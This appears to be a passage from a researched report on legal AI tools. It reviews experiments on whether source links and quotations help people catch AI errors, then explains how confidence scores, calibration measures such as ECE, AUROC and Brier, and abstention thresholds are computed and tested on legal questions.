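The closest legal experiment is a trial of the Default Assistant, the quote-first system for reviewing debt cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 66 law students. The students first had 80 minutes of training, which a court research attorney helped to design. Each student then reviewed 12 case files, with up to ten minutes per file, and decided whether each file met seven legal requirements.

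The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of two websites. Both showed the case files and the same checklist, and one also showed the assistant's recommendation on each item, with its linked quotations. Each group completed 204 reviews. Three research assistants independently labelled every file, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students without it, a gain of 5.3 points. They were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49, which cut the time for a whole file from nearly six minutes to a little over four. The largest time savings, 30% to 34%, came on requirements where a reviewer has to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. The students' confidence in their own decisions rose by 2.2 points out of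 100, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The published precision and recall figures are enough to work out roughly where the extra accuracy came from. In the table, a defect is a requirement the file failed to meet, and a false alarm is a requirement the file met but the student rejected.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without assistant | Found with assistant | False alarms without | False alarms with |
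|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Two requirements with no defects | 0 | – | – | 17 | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

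The assisted students made about 76 fewer errors. They raised 68 fewer false alarms but found only eight more defects. Six of the eight concerned one requirement, that the plaintiff's request must not exceed what the complaint asked for. Recall on that requirement rose from 0.61 to 0.94, but false alarms also rose, so accuracy barely changed. Worledge and colleagues attribute the change in recall to one or two cases, although their figures imply six of the 18 defects.

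With so few defects, small changes in the sample can reverse a result. Worledge and colleagues reported a slight fall in recall on the written-off balance in an earlier version of the paper, which used 217 reviews per group, but a slight rise in the later version. Unassisted students found eight of the 11 defects serious enough to bar a judgment altogether, and assisted students found nine.

#### Did the students catch the assistant's mistakes?

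Finding defects in a plaintiff's papers is a different task from finding errors in an AI system's advice, because a student can find the defects simply by following good advice. The assistant on its own was right on about 92.6% of requirements, so a student who copied every recommendation without opening a file would have gained more than four of the 5.3 points.

Worledge and colleagues found that the students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. There were about 106 of these in 1,428 decisions, so the students followed at most 52 or so. They made about 91 errors in total, so at least 39 must have come from overruling a correct recommendation.

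Students still relied on the assistant somewhat too much. On the items it got wrong, students without it tended to do slightly better than students with it, though these losses were small compared with the gains from accepting correct recommendations. This comparison begins to provide the evidence Williams found missing on how likely users are to notice an error.

The trial can't isolate the effect of the quotations because no group saw recommendations without citations, or highlighted quotations without a recommendation. The gain may have come from the advice, the quotations or having both on one screen. The paper also doesn't report how often students opened the highlighted pages. A third group with uncited recommendations would separate these explanations, and comparing how each group handled the assistant's wrong recommendations would show whether quotations help people catch them.

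#### From the classroom to the court

The results may differ in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which helped to design the assistant. Its research attorneys know the task far better than the students did, but they spend about four minutes on a file and don't use the study's explicit checklist. They also seem to miss defects, whereas the unassisted students rejected too many valid files. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the requirements studied, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. The assistant would therefore have fewer false alarms to remove in the court than it had in the study, and more missed defects to find.

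Reviewers' habits may also change with time. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations may stop reading the quotations, and a four-hour session is too short to show that. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

The task also suits source links unusually well, because the evidence is a closed file, the questions never change, and a reader can compare a quotation such as "the date of last payment was December 4, 2022" with the page in seconds. An answer about an appeal deadline is harder to check, because the reader has to decide whether the cited rule governs the case.

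### Other experiments on legal work

An earlier experiment separated pointing to a passage from describing it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to read as plain text, with AI highlighting of key passages, with a one-sentence AI summary, or with both. The students had to find particular text in each complaint and judge the complaint's quality.

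Highlighting cut the time by about 30% without lowering any measure of quality. Summaries changed neither speed nor quality. Students who had both were faster than those with no help, but slower than those with highlighting alone, perhaps because they also had to read the summary. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, and the model was already in commercial use.

Nielsen and colleagues built on a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues, which timed two legally trained employees as they checked AI-written summaries of complaints. Average checking time fell from 148 seconds to 83 with highlighting that shaded words according to the weight the model had given them when it wrote the summary. A second kind of highlighting, which marked words in the complaint that also appeared in the summary, saved no time. In interviews, both employees said the first kind made them trust the summaries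 more.

A study of two people is weak evidence about lawyers in general, but it is an early case in which displaying sources raised both speed and trust. Neither study establishes whether the extra speed led participants to miss AI errors. The 2024 experiment measured the quality of the students' work, which would have suffered if the highlighting had seriously misled them, but it did not include deliberately wrong highlights to test whether students noticed them.

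A newer trial looked at the errors left in finished work. According to AI World (2026), Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six legal tasks using Vincent AI (which retrieves sources), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. The AI tools raised productivity by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. This is encouraging for retrieval, but it is unclear whether the students used the sources to catch Vincent AI's errors or the tool made fewer errors in the first place.

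#### Practising lawyers and judges

Nearly all of these participants were students. Worledge and colleagues review an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025), in which four practising lawyers who specialise in software checked whether dataset licences permitted a given use. An AI model saved them a lot of time, but the researchers did not measure whether their accuracy changed.

Research on judges mostly concerns a different tool, the risk score, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, finds no sign that judges use the scores as a substitute for thinking. Some judges largely ignore them. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study of Virginia, where judges departed from the scores often enough that the policy did not achieve its purpose of reducing the overall rate of imprisonment. The judges were more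 lenient than the scores suggested towards young defendants and less lenient towards Black defendants.

These findings are weak evidence of how judges would treat a cited legal answer. A risk score is a single number about an uncertain future, about which experienced judges have their own views. An AI research answer is finished legal prose with authorities attached, much like the memoranda judges already receive from their clerks. The review also covers only a few risk tools, nearly all American.

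### Checking made easier, or made to seem unnecessary

One of two opposing accounts holds that links make answers easier to check. Without a link, a reader who doubts the 30-day deadline has to work out which rules apply, find them and locate the right paragraph. A link takes the reader directly to the rule, so more readers should check and more errors should be found. This is the reasoning behind the Default Assistant. Worledge and colleagues draw on earlier work by Fok and Weld, who argue that an explanation improves decisions only when it helps the user verify the answer. An explanation that merely describes the system's reasoning can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

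In the second account, the link works as a sign of credibility. Readers have learned from court opinions, encyclopedias and academic papers that careful writers cite sources. When they see a citation, they assume that somebody has checked it and skip the check that the link was supposed to make easier. A wrong answer therefore does more harm with a link than without one.

Both effects can occur in the same reader. Which is larger depends on how often people open sources and what they find there, and the best evidence on both questions comes from outside law.

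#### An experiment that measured both rates

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults to answer difficult questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether or not more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions, and Theta was right on four and wrong on four. In each set of four, one of Theta's answers came with an explanation, one with three source links, one with both and one with neither. Participants could open the links but had to agree not to search the web.

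Each question had only two possible answers, so the results convert directly into acceptance and catch rates. The last two columns show what happened when Theta was wrong.

| Display | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Confidence in own answer (1–7) | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 | 83 seconds |
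| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, like the trust-raising feature in the earlier invented example. Sources raised people's acceptance of right answers by about six points and the share of wrong answers they caught by ten. Taken alone, the rise in acceptance might be due to chance, but there is strong statistical evidence that sources affected responses to right and wrong answers differently.

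When Theta was wrong in this experiment, people who saw sources were more confident in their final answers than people who saw the answer alone, although about two-thirds of those shown sources had accepted the error. They also spent about half a minute longer on each wrong answer. Assisted students in the default-judgment trial were faster, but their alternative was searching 55 pages by hand. Theta's users had nothing to search, so reading a source could only add to their work.

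The best display depends on how often the system is right. With Theta's 50% accuracy, sources alone produced the most correct decisions. For a system that is right 80 times out of 100, the same rates would give 65 correct decisions with sources alone and 69 with sources and an explanation, though readers would also accept about 15 wrong answers instead of 14. Adding the explanation produces more correct decisions once accuracy exceeds about 57%. Legal answers usually need an explanation, because an answer without reasons is of little use to a lawyer or a court, so the more relevant comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources raised the share of wrong answers that readers caught from 17.2% to 23.1%, which means they still accepted more than three-quarters of them.

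The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. A lawyer working in a familiar field should do better than the participants did. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues found that all of the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one under a wrong answer would often find a figure that contradicted it. A reader who opens Rule 4(a)(1)(A) to check the 30-day answer gets much less help.

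Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions. One, for example, said that Brazil held more than two-thirds of the continent's people, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30% of the self-contradictory answers and 17% of the consistent wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. The 30-day answer could also contain one if it named the Department of Veterans Affairs as the opponent and then applied the rule for private parties, but only a reader who knew that the distinction mattered would notice.

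#### An experiment on trust alone

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants saw citations found by a web search on the answer, while others saw citations taken from other people's questions, so a reply about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

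People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones, so at least some people noticed that they didn't match the answers. The citations appeared only as small bracketed numbers, and readers had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address, so most of the extra trust must have come from the numbers themselves.

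Ding and colleagues did not record whether the chatbot's answers were correct, so their results don't show whether the extra trust was deserved or whether anyone caught an error. The results do support the idea that a citation can reassure readers who never look at it. Answers with random citations had no advantage when people inspected the citations. They scored 7.55 on average, against 7.73 for answers with no citation.

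### How often people look

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people hovered over a citation number to see the source's address in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Hovering is a much weaker check than opening the page, and more than half of the people who saw citations never hovered over one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened at least one source for about 26% of the answers that had any. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them.

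People check sources more when someone is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues held video calls with 16 people who explained their reasoning while using ChatGPT and who opened sources about 64% of the time. Experiments with supervised participants may therefore overstate how much a lawyer working alone would check.

The effect of a link on the catch rate has two parts:

Catch rate = o × d + (1 − o) × s

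- o is the share of wrong answers for which the reader opens a source
- d is the share of those that the reader then rejects
- s is the share of the others that the reader rejects anyway

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants opened a source for 25% of the wrong answers that had one. They rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers whose sources they opened and 24.2% of those whose sources they didn't, or about 27% overall (0.25 × 0.370 + 0.75 × 0.242). When wrong answers had no sources, participants rejected 19.5% of them, averaged over answers with and without explanations.

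Easier checking raises o, while false reassurance lowers s. With o and d at these values, the links would have done more harm than good if s had fallen below about 14%. It did not fall that far, so the links helped overall on these questions. But if the sources had been misgrounded in a way that few readers could spot, and d had been only 10%, s would have had to stay above 23% for the links to help at all, which is more than people managed without links.

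The value of d is low even in the favourable case. People who opened a source under a wrong answer still accepted the answer nearly two-thirds of the time. Some may have opened the wrong one of the three links, or skimmed a long page without finding the relevant figure. Comparing them with people who did not open a source is also imperfect, because people chose whether to look, and those who did may already have been more careful.

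Designers can make sources easier to check. Printing the quotation beside the answer, as the Default Assistant does, lets readers see it without clicking. Highlighting the passage on its original page saves them from searching for it. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, because their participants seemed slightly less likely to open a link when they had an explanation to read. None of these changes helps much if the passage appears to support the wrong answer.

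### What lawyers say about checking

Lawyers have stronger reasons to check than volunteers answering trivia, because they sign their work and a court or client can hold them responsible for it. All 17 public defence professionals interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* insisted that a person must verify AI output. Those who use AI transcripts of recordings, for example, said they search for a keyword and then play the original at that point to check the transcript.

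Reading the source also reveals problems that checking whether it exists would miss. One research attorney asked an AI tool about the standard for declaring a mistrial because of conduct after the trial. The tool returned a real case that had involved a mistrial, but the decision concerned the defendant's second trial and did not discuss that standard.

In *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers who handle transactions and compliance and mostly work with Chinese company registers and regulations. These lawyers trace each AI citation to the official text and compare the two. One explained that false information from AI is often logically organised and seems well supported, so lawyers find out that the original doesn't exist only when they search for it.

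Tracing an AI answer back to its sources can take longer than doing the work by hand. The lawyer has to read the answer, find the sources, and check whether the system left out or distorted anything. The Default Assistant saved time because its quotations came from a file that the reviewer already had open. A summary of scattered registers and regulations may save no time once the lawyer has verified it.

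Readers also need access to the sources. One public defender who takes court appointments can't afford Westlaw and relies on a free database that comes with state bar membership. A link to a case behind a paywall is little help to a lawyer in that position, even if it points to the exact passage.

#### Stated habits and actual ones

Interviews record what people say they do, and responsible lawyers are expected to say that they check. Most of the public defence professionals had not used AI for work, so many were describing what they would do. One of them thought that colleagues under time pressure would be tempted to accept AI output at face value, and wanted a rule requiring a human check. The hundreds of court decisions about lawyers who filed invented cases show that the temptation is real, but not how common it is among lawyers who use these tools.

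Some people may learn to check only after something has gone wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The survey can't establish which came first, since students who check more will also find more fabrications. If bad experiences do teach people to check, users of more reliable tools will have fewer of them and may be less careful when errors do occur.

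Several public defence professionals said they would do their own research as well as follow the links, because an AI answer may be incomplete or one-sided. A lawyer interviewed by Han and colleagues described a similar problem with public registers, some of which are updated late. When a record is missing, the lawyer can't tell whether it doesn't exist or just hasn't been published yet.

To make checking faster, the lawyers wanted every factual statement to carry its source, the date the system retrieved it, and a link to the official register or a screenshot of it. One asked for a map from each legal issue to the facts and then to the legal basis, with the full text a click away. Another wanted help deciding which statements to check first, and proposed labels such as "information from the official website, credibility 99%".

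## How a confidence score is computed and tested

A label such as "credibility 99%" could mean that the website is official, that a passage on it closely matches the answer, or that 99 in 100 such answers are right. Most readers would probably assume the last, but few scores measure that directly. Developers compute scores in four main ways, each using different information.

### Where the number comes from

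#### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software can combine these probabilities into a score for the answer. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), a paper on when models should decline to answer, computes such a score from the five most probable tokens.

The score measures how predictable the wording was to the model. For a one-word answer, that comes close to measuring confidence in the answer itself. In a paragraph of legal advice, the score falls whenever the model could have phrased a correct statement in several ways. It can also be high for a wrong statement. Text about American civil appeals often mentions 30 days, so "30" is a likely word after "within", even when a different deadline applies because of who the opponent is.

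Decision models run on language models but avoid the wording problem because they return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026, and Demir tested it and three others on the holdings of American cases. Decision models suit closed questions, such as whether a case supports a statement, but someone has to supply the options.

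#### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence in an answer, as a percentage or on a scale of 1 to 10. This works with any model, including those whose vendors don't disclose token probabilities. But the model generates the rating in the same way as the rest of its text, and the rating may be only weakly related to the answer's accuracy.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked inside three open models for the source of the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy. They found one internal signal that tracked whether the model was likely to be right and another that tracked its stated confidence, but the two were unrelated. The mismatch grew when the model had to reason through a problem and state its confidence at the same time. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal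 improved calibration substantially, but this requires access to the model's internals.

Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answers when the user had supplied them and when the model had. Confidence in some wrong answers was close to 0% when they appeared as the user's and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's.

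In the appeal-deadline example, failing to account for the federal agency does not lower the model's confidence score. The model may give 30 days a very high score because that is the answer to the more common question about private parties.

#### Agreement across repeated answers

Someone who is guessing may give a different answer each time. Vaquill, a legal AI company, applies this idea to language models in *Knowing When You Do Not Know*, which describes its own scoring method. Its system runs the same question through the model several times with the same source passages, at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes the model's word choices more varied. It then extracts dates, numbers, names and holdings from each answer and measures how much these details overlap.

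The overlap measures how stable the answer is, so it can expose an invented case name that changes from one attempt to the next, but not an error that the model repeats. If the search returned only Rule 4(a)(1)(A), the model would read the same passage on every attempt and probably give the same 30 days. Asking different models helps only if they make different mistakes. On one of Demir's questions that listed no correct holding, all six general-purpose models picked the same wrong one, while three of the four decision models answered "none of these".

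Generating repeated answers costs two to five times as much, so Vaquill does it only on its slower "deep" tier, and only when an earlier source check gave a doubtful result. The 30-day answer would therefore go untested if it cleanly matched a source. The temperature setting has no effect on some reasoning models, which return nearly identical answers each time. For these models, Vaquill samples a different model instead, so the score measures how stable that other model's answers are.

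#### Checking each claim against the sources

Another method compares the finished answer with the documents the system retrieved. Vaquill splits both into sentences and matches each sentence in the answer with the closest one in the documents. An exact copy scores highest, and any other match gets a score that combines several measures of shared wording. The answer's overall score is the average of its sentence scores.

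This measures how much of the answer resembles the sources, so the 30-day answer should score well. Averaging can also hide an important gap. If nine sentences of background score 1 and the sentence with the deadline scores 0, the answer still averages 0.9.

A language model could compare meanings instead of words, but Verma found in tests that models often accept a page because it covers the right topic. A match also doesn't show that the model that wrote the answer used the source. *LabourCrew* (2026), a paper on AI answers about labour law, cites research by Wallat and colleagues showing that models often form a statement first and attach a citation later.

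### Support, agreement and correctness

How well a retrieved passage supports an answer, how often sampled answers agree and whether the answer is legally correct are three different things. The table shows how they could vary in advice to a person who has lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs.

| Answer | What the search found | Does a passage support it? | Do repeated answers agree? | Is it correct? |
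|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Only the general rule | Apparently | Probably | No |
| 60 days | Only the general rule | No | Perhaps not | Yes |
| 60 days | The rule for federal agencies | Yes | Probably | Yes |

A score based on support and agreement would be about the same for the wrong answer in the top row and the right answer in the bottom row, and lower for the right answer in the middle row.

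The passages experts find useful can also differ from those with high retrieval scores. *What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a drafting tool for UK judges that suggests sentences from about 4,000 earlier judgments and writes nothing itself. When a judge asks for a suggestion, the tool ranks sentences by their cosine similarity to the last 100 characters of the draft. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are when software represents each as a list of numbers.

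The researchers tested four versions of the tool on eight sample texts, with ten suggestions for each text. They graded every suggestion on whether it offered a genuine legal analogy, and an expert in Irish and UK common law corrected the grades. Suggestions with a similarity of 0.85 or more were often near copies of the sentence in the draft, and many of the highest-scoring suggestions received the lowest grades. A judge who sees ten versions of one famous passage could easily think that ten courts had independently reached the same view.

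The version the expert ranked first had an average similarity of 0.654, slightly below the 0.669 of the version ranked second. The expert's ranking and the similarity scores agreed on third and fourth place. The grades for individual suggestions are better evidence of a mismatch between the expert's judgment and the similarity scores, although they come from a small test with one expert.

### Measuring calibration

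To test a score, someone needs a set of questions with known answers. The tester groups the system's answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that was right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average stated confidence|

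This invented example has 100 answers in three groups.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × group's share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 74% | | **0.10** |

Even with an error of 0.10, a user who trusts only the top group gets 12 wrong answers in 60. If the 95% score were accurate, three would be wrong. The formula also counts underconfidence, as in the bottom group, the same as overconfidence, although overconfidence is more likely to make someone miss a deadline.

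A score can have no calibration error and still be useless for finding mistakes. Suppose 100 people ask about their appeal deadline, and five of them have a different deadline because they sued a federal agency. The system tells all of them 30 days and marks every answer 95%. Exactly 95 answers are right, so the ECE is zero, but the five people given the wrong deadline see the same score as everyone else. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any system that scores every answer at the system's overall accuracy.

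Testers therefore also measure discrimination, meaning whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 when the scores carry no information. AUROC is 0.61 in the three-group example and 0.5 in the appeal-deadline example.

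Some researchers also use "calibration" for this. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which tested 20 models on six benchmarks including a legal one, uses the word only in this sense. A vendor that calls its score "calibrated" could mean either sense.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The three-group example scores 0.199. Giving all 100 answers a confidence of 74% would score slightly better, at 0.192, but readers could not then tell which answers to check. A useful test report would therefore give the number of right and wrong answers at each confidence level as well as a summary figure.

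### Tests on legal questions

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 4 and other public models verifiable questions about federal court cases. The models hallucinated at least 58% of the time and did not reliably predict when they would do so. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Newer models can still be badly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence on 200 questions about spatial reasoning, mathematics, word lookup and things nobody could know. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and reporting suitably low confidence. Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in calibration. On one general test in *Confidence Calibration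 in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models averaged 54.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.037, while chat models averaged 52.8% with an ECE of 0.150.

Neither result concerns legal questions, and few studies have measured the calibration of current models on law. Demir found an ECE of 0.056 for Jev on questions about case holdings, including some questions that listed no correct answer. Demir did not ask the general-purpose models for a confidence score in the main test, so there is no comparable figure for them.

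Training can remove much of a model's calibration error without making the model reliable. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions about holdings. The model's ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025, and its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 63.8%. Its probabilities then closely matched its accuracy, but it still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

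#### Confident errors on Indian contract law

John and colleagues tested three consumer products in early 2026: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, the free version of Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. They wrote 60 scenarios from Indian contract law, removed names and dates, and asked for a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Their high-confidence error rate is the share of all 60 answers that were wrong and had a score of 9 or 10.

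| System | Right | Wrong | Wrong with a score of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 9.4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 9.1 |

All of Meta AI's errors had a confidence score of 9 or 10, as did more than half of the errors by the other two. In one answer, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for a seller to fix a breach, although the statute requires 30 days' written notice. Meta AI gave 10 out of 10 to an answer that treated a disputed point as settled, based on a Supreme Court ruling that the court had since recalled.

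The rate combines accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't measure calibration, as John and colleagues acknowledge. ChatGPT had the lowest rate despite having the highest average confidence, because it made fewer mistakes. To judge how far to trust a score of 9, a user would also need to know how many right answers had a score of 9 or 10.

The prompt probably raised the scores, because it told each system to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which left little room to express doubt. The sample is also small. The difference between ChatGPT's four confident errors and Perplexity's nine could easily be due to chance, although the gap between four and 19 is unlikely to be.

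John and colleagues suggest that older judgments outweigh recent statutes in the models' training, and they included ten scenarios about a 2018 amendment to test this. The three systems got seven, six and five of these right, only one fewer each than in the category on damages and contract terms. The researchers accept that their method can't establish the cause of the difference.

A survey of 380 Indian law students found that 78.9% had come across a fabricated citation and 71.1% had no formal training in AI ethics. About half (52.6%) said they checked AI output only "sometimes". The students came from several kinds of law school, but they were a convenience sample, and the sample's size doesn't make it representative. The survey also relied on students' own accounts of their habits and didn't test how they responded to confidence scores.

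### Declining to answer

A system can abstain, or withhold an answer, when its confidence score falls below a threshold. This keeps some wrong answers from users but also withholds some right ones. The table shows the harm from each of two thresholds in the three-group example, first if a wrong answer is as bad as a withheld right one, and then if it is five times as bad.

| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld | Cost if equally bad | Cost if wrong answers are five times as bad |
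|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 130 |
| 50% | 90 | 21 | 5 | 26 | 110 |
| 80% | 60 | 12 | 26 | 38 | 86 |

*Answering the Wrong Question* tries every confidence threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on questions with known answers and keeps the one that does the least harm, counting a wrong answer and a withheld right answer equally. In this example, abstaining would have no benefit under that weighting. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a withheld right one, the 80% threshold is best, although it withholds more than a third of the right answers.

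A developer can instead set a maximum error rate for the answers that users see. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the threshold that shows the most answers within the limit. In the example, 12 errors in 60 answers mean the true error rate could be as high as about 30%, so a developer using the 80% threshold couldn't promise a maximum of 5%. Such a promise also assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, and a new statute or an unfamiliar court could break that assumption. According to *LabourCrew*, nobody had applied a related family of methods to law by September 2026.

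#### The trade-off in legal citations

Demir measured both kinds of mistake on the questions about holdings. The table gives results for three decision models and two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% |
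| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |

Jev picked the fewest wrong holdings but also rejected about a quarter of the right ones. A user can make a decision model more or less cautious by moving the threshold on its probability of "none". In Demir's test, each general-purpose model gave a single answer, with no threshold to adjust. Even so, Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than any decision model set to the same level of caution.

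Combining two models reduced errors further. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the other questions to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models was to send more than half of the questions to a person.

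Demir knows of no measurement of the real cost ratio in legal research, and argues that the lawyer or firm should choose the ratio, not the vendor. The test is also narrower than legal practice, because it covers only swapped holdings from American cases and not other problems, such as overruled cases or cases from the wrong state.

#### How often leading models guess

The research company Artificial Analysis measures how models respond when they don't know a fact. Its test covers six fields, including law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as follows:

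Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. Magesh and colleagues used the same term for a share of all questions, so the two rates are not comparable.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

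A system can have a low error rate and still leave many questions unanswered. The published scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones, can be used to estimate the results a user would get per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 12 | about 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | about 37 |
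| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | about 50 |

By this estimate, Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. But it answers so many questions correctly that it still gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a misleading answer, but it fails to give a full answer about half the time. A person with no other source of legal help might prefer Fable, while a lawyer who can look up the missing answers might prefer Argon.

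These figures measure factual recall across six fields, so they are only indirect evidence about legal products that search before answering. They also record whether a model declined to answer, but not whether answers given with a stated confidence of 90% would have been correct about 90% of the time.

### What products disclose about their scores

Paxton AI, a legal research product, labels its answers low, medium or high confidence. LawNext's *Paxton AI releases benchmarking data* (2024) reports that the label reflects the relevance of the context, the evidence provided and the complexity of the query, but gives no formula.

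Paxton AI's *Confidence Indicator*, a help page, shows the label changing as a user improves a question. A vague request about child custody in Pennsylvania and New York City gets "low". Adding details about the family raises it to "medium", and asking a focused question about what courts in each state consider raises it to "high". The label depends partly on how well the user asked, so it gives useful feedback on the question. But a precise question can still get a wrong answer, and the appeal question is already quite precise.

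Paxton AI announced the label in 2024 together with a result of about 94% accuracy on 1,600 tasks. The system answered 83.3% of them correctly, hallucinated on 5.3% and abstained on 11.4%. The 94% leaves out the abstentions:

83.3 ÷ (83.3 + 5.3) ≈ 94%

The tasks were to identify facts such as which court decided a case or who wrote the majority opinion. The announcement doesn't report results by confidence label, so it doesn't show whether "high" answers are right more often than "low" ones.

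Law Cyborg shows an "estimated certainty score" as a percentage. Its *Source Citations & Confidence Notes* says that a higher score means the system found a close, direct match to the question in its sources. The score can fall when the sources offer only indirect support or when the task calls for a value judgment, such as drafting an email to a client. Law Cyborg's help site gives the same explanation for a product called Nylon. Neither version of the page gives a formula or the share of answers that were right at each percentage. The explanation describes how well the sources match the question, though a user who sees 90% may take it as the chance that the answer is correct.

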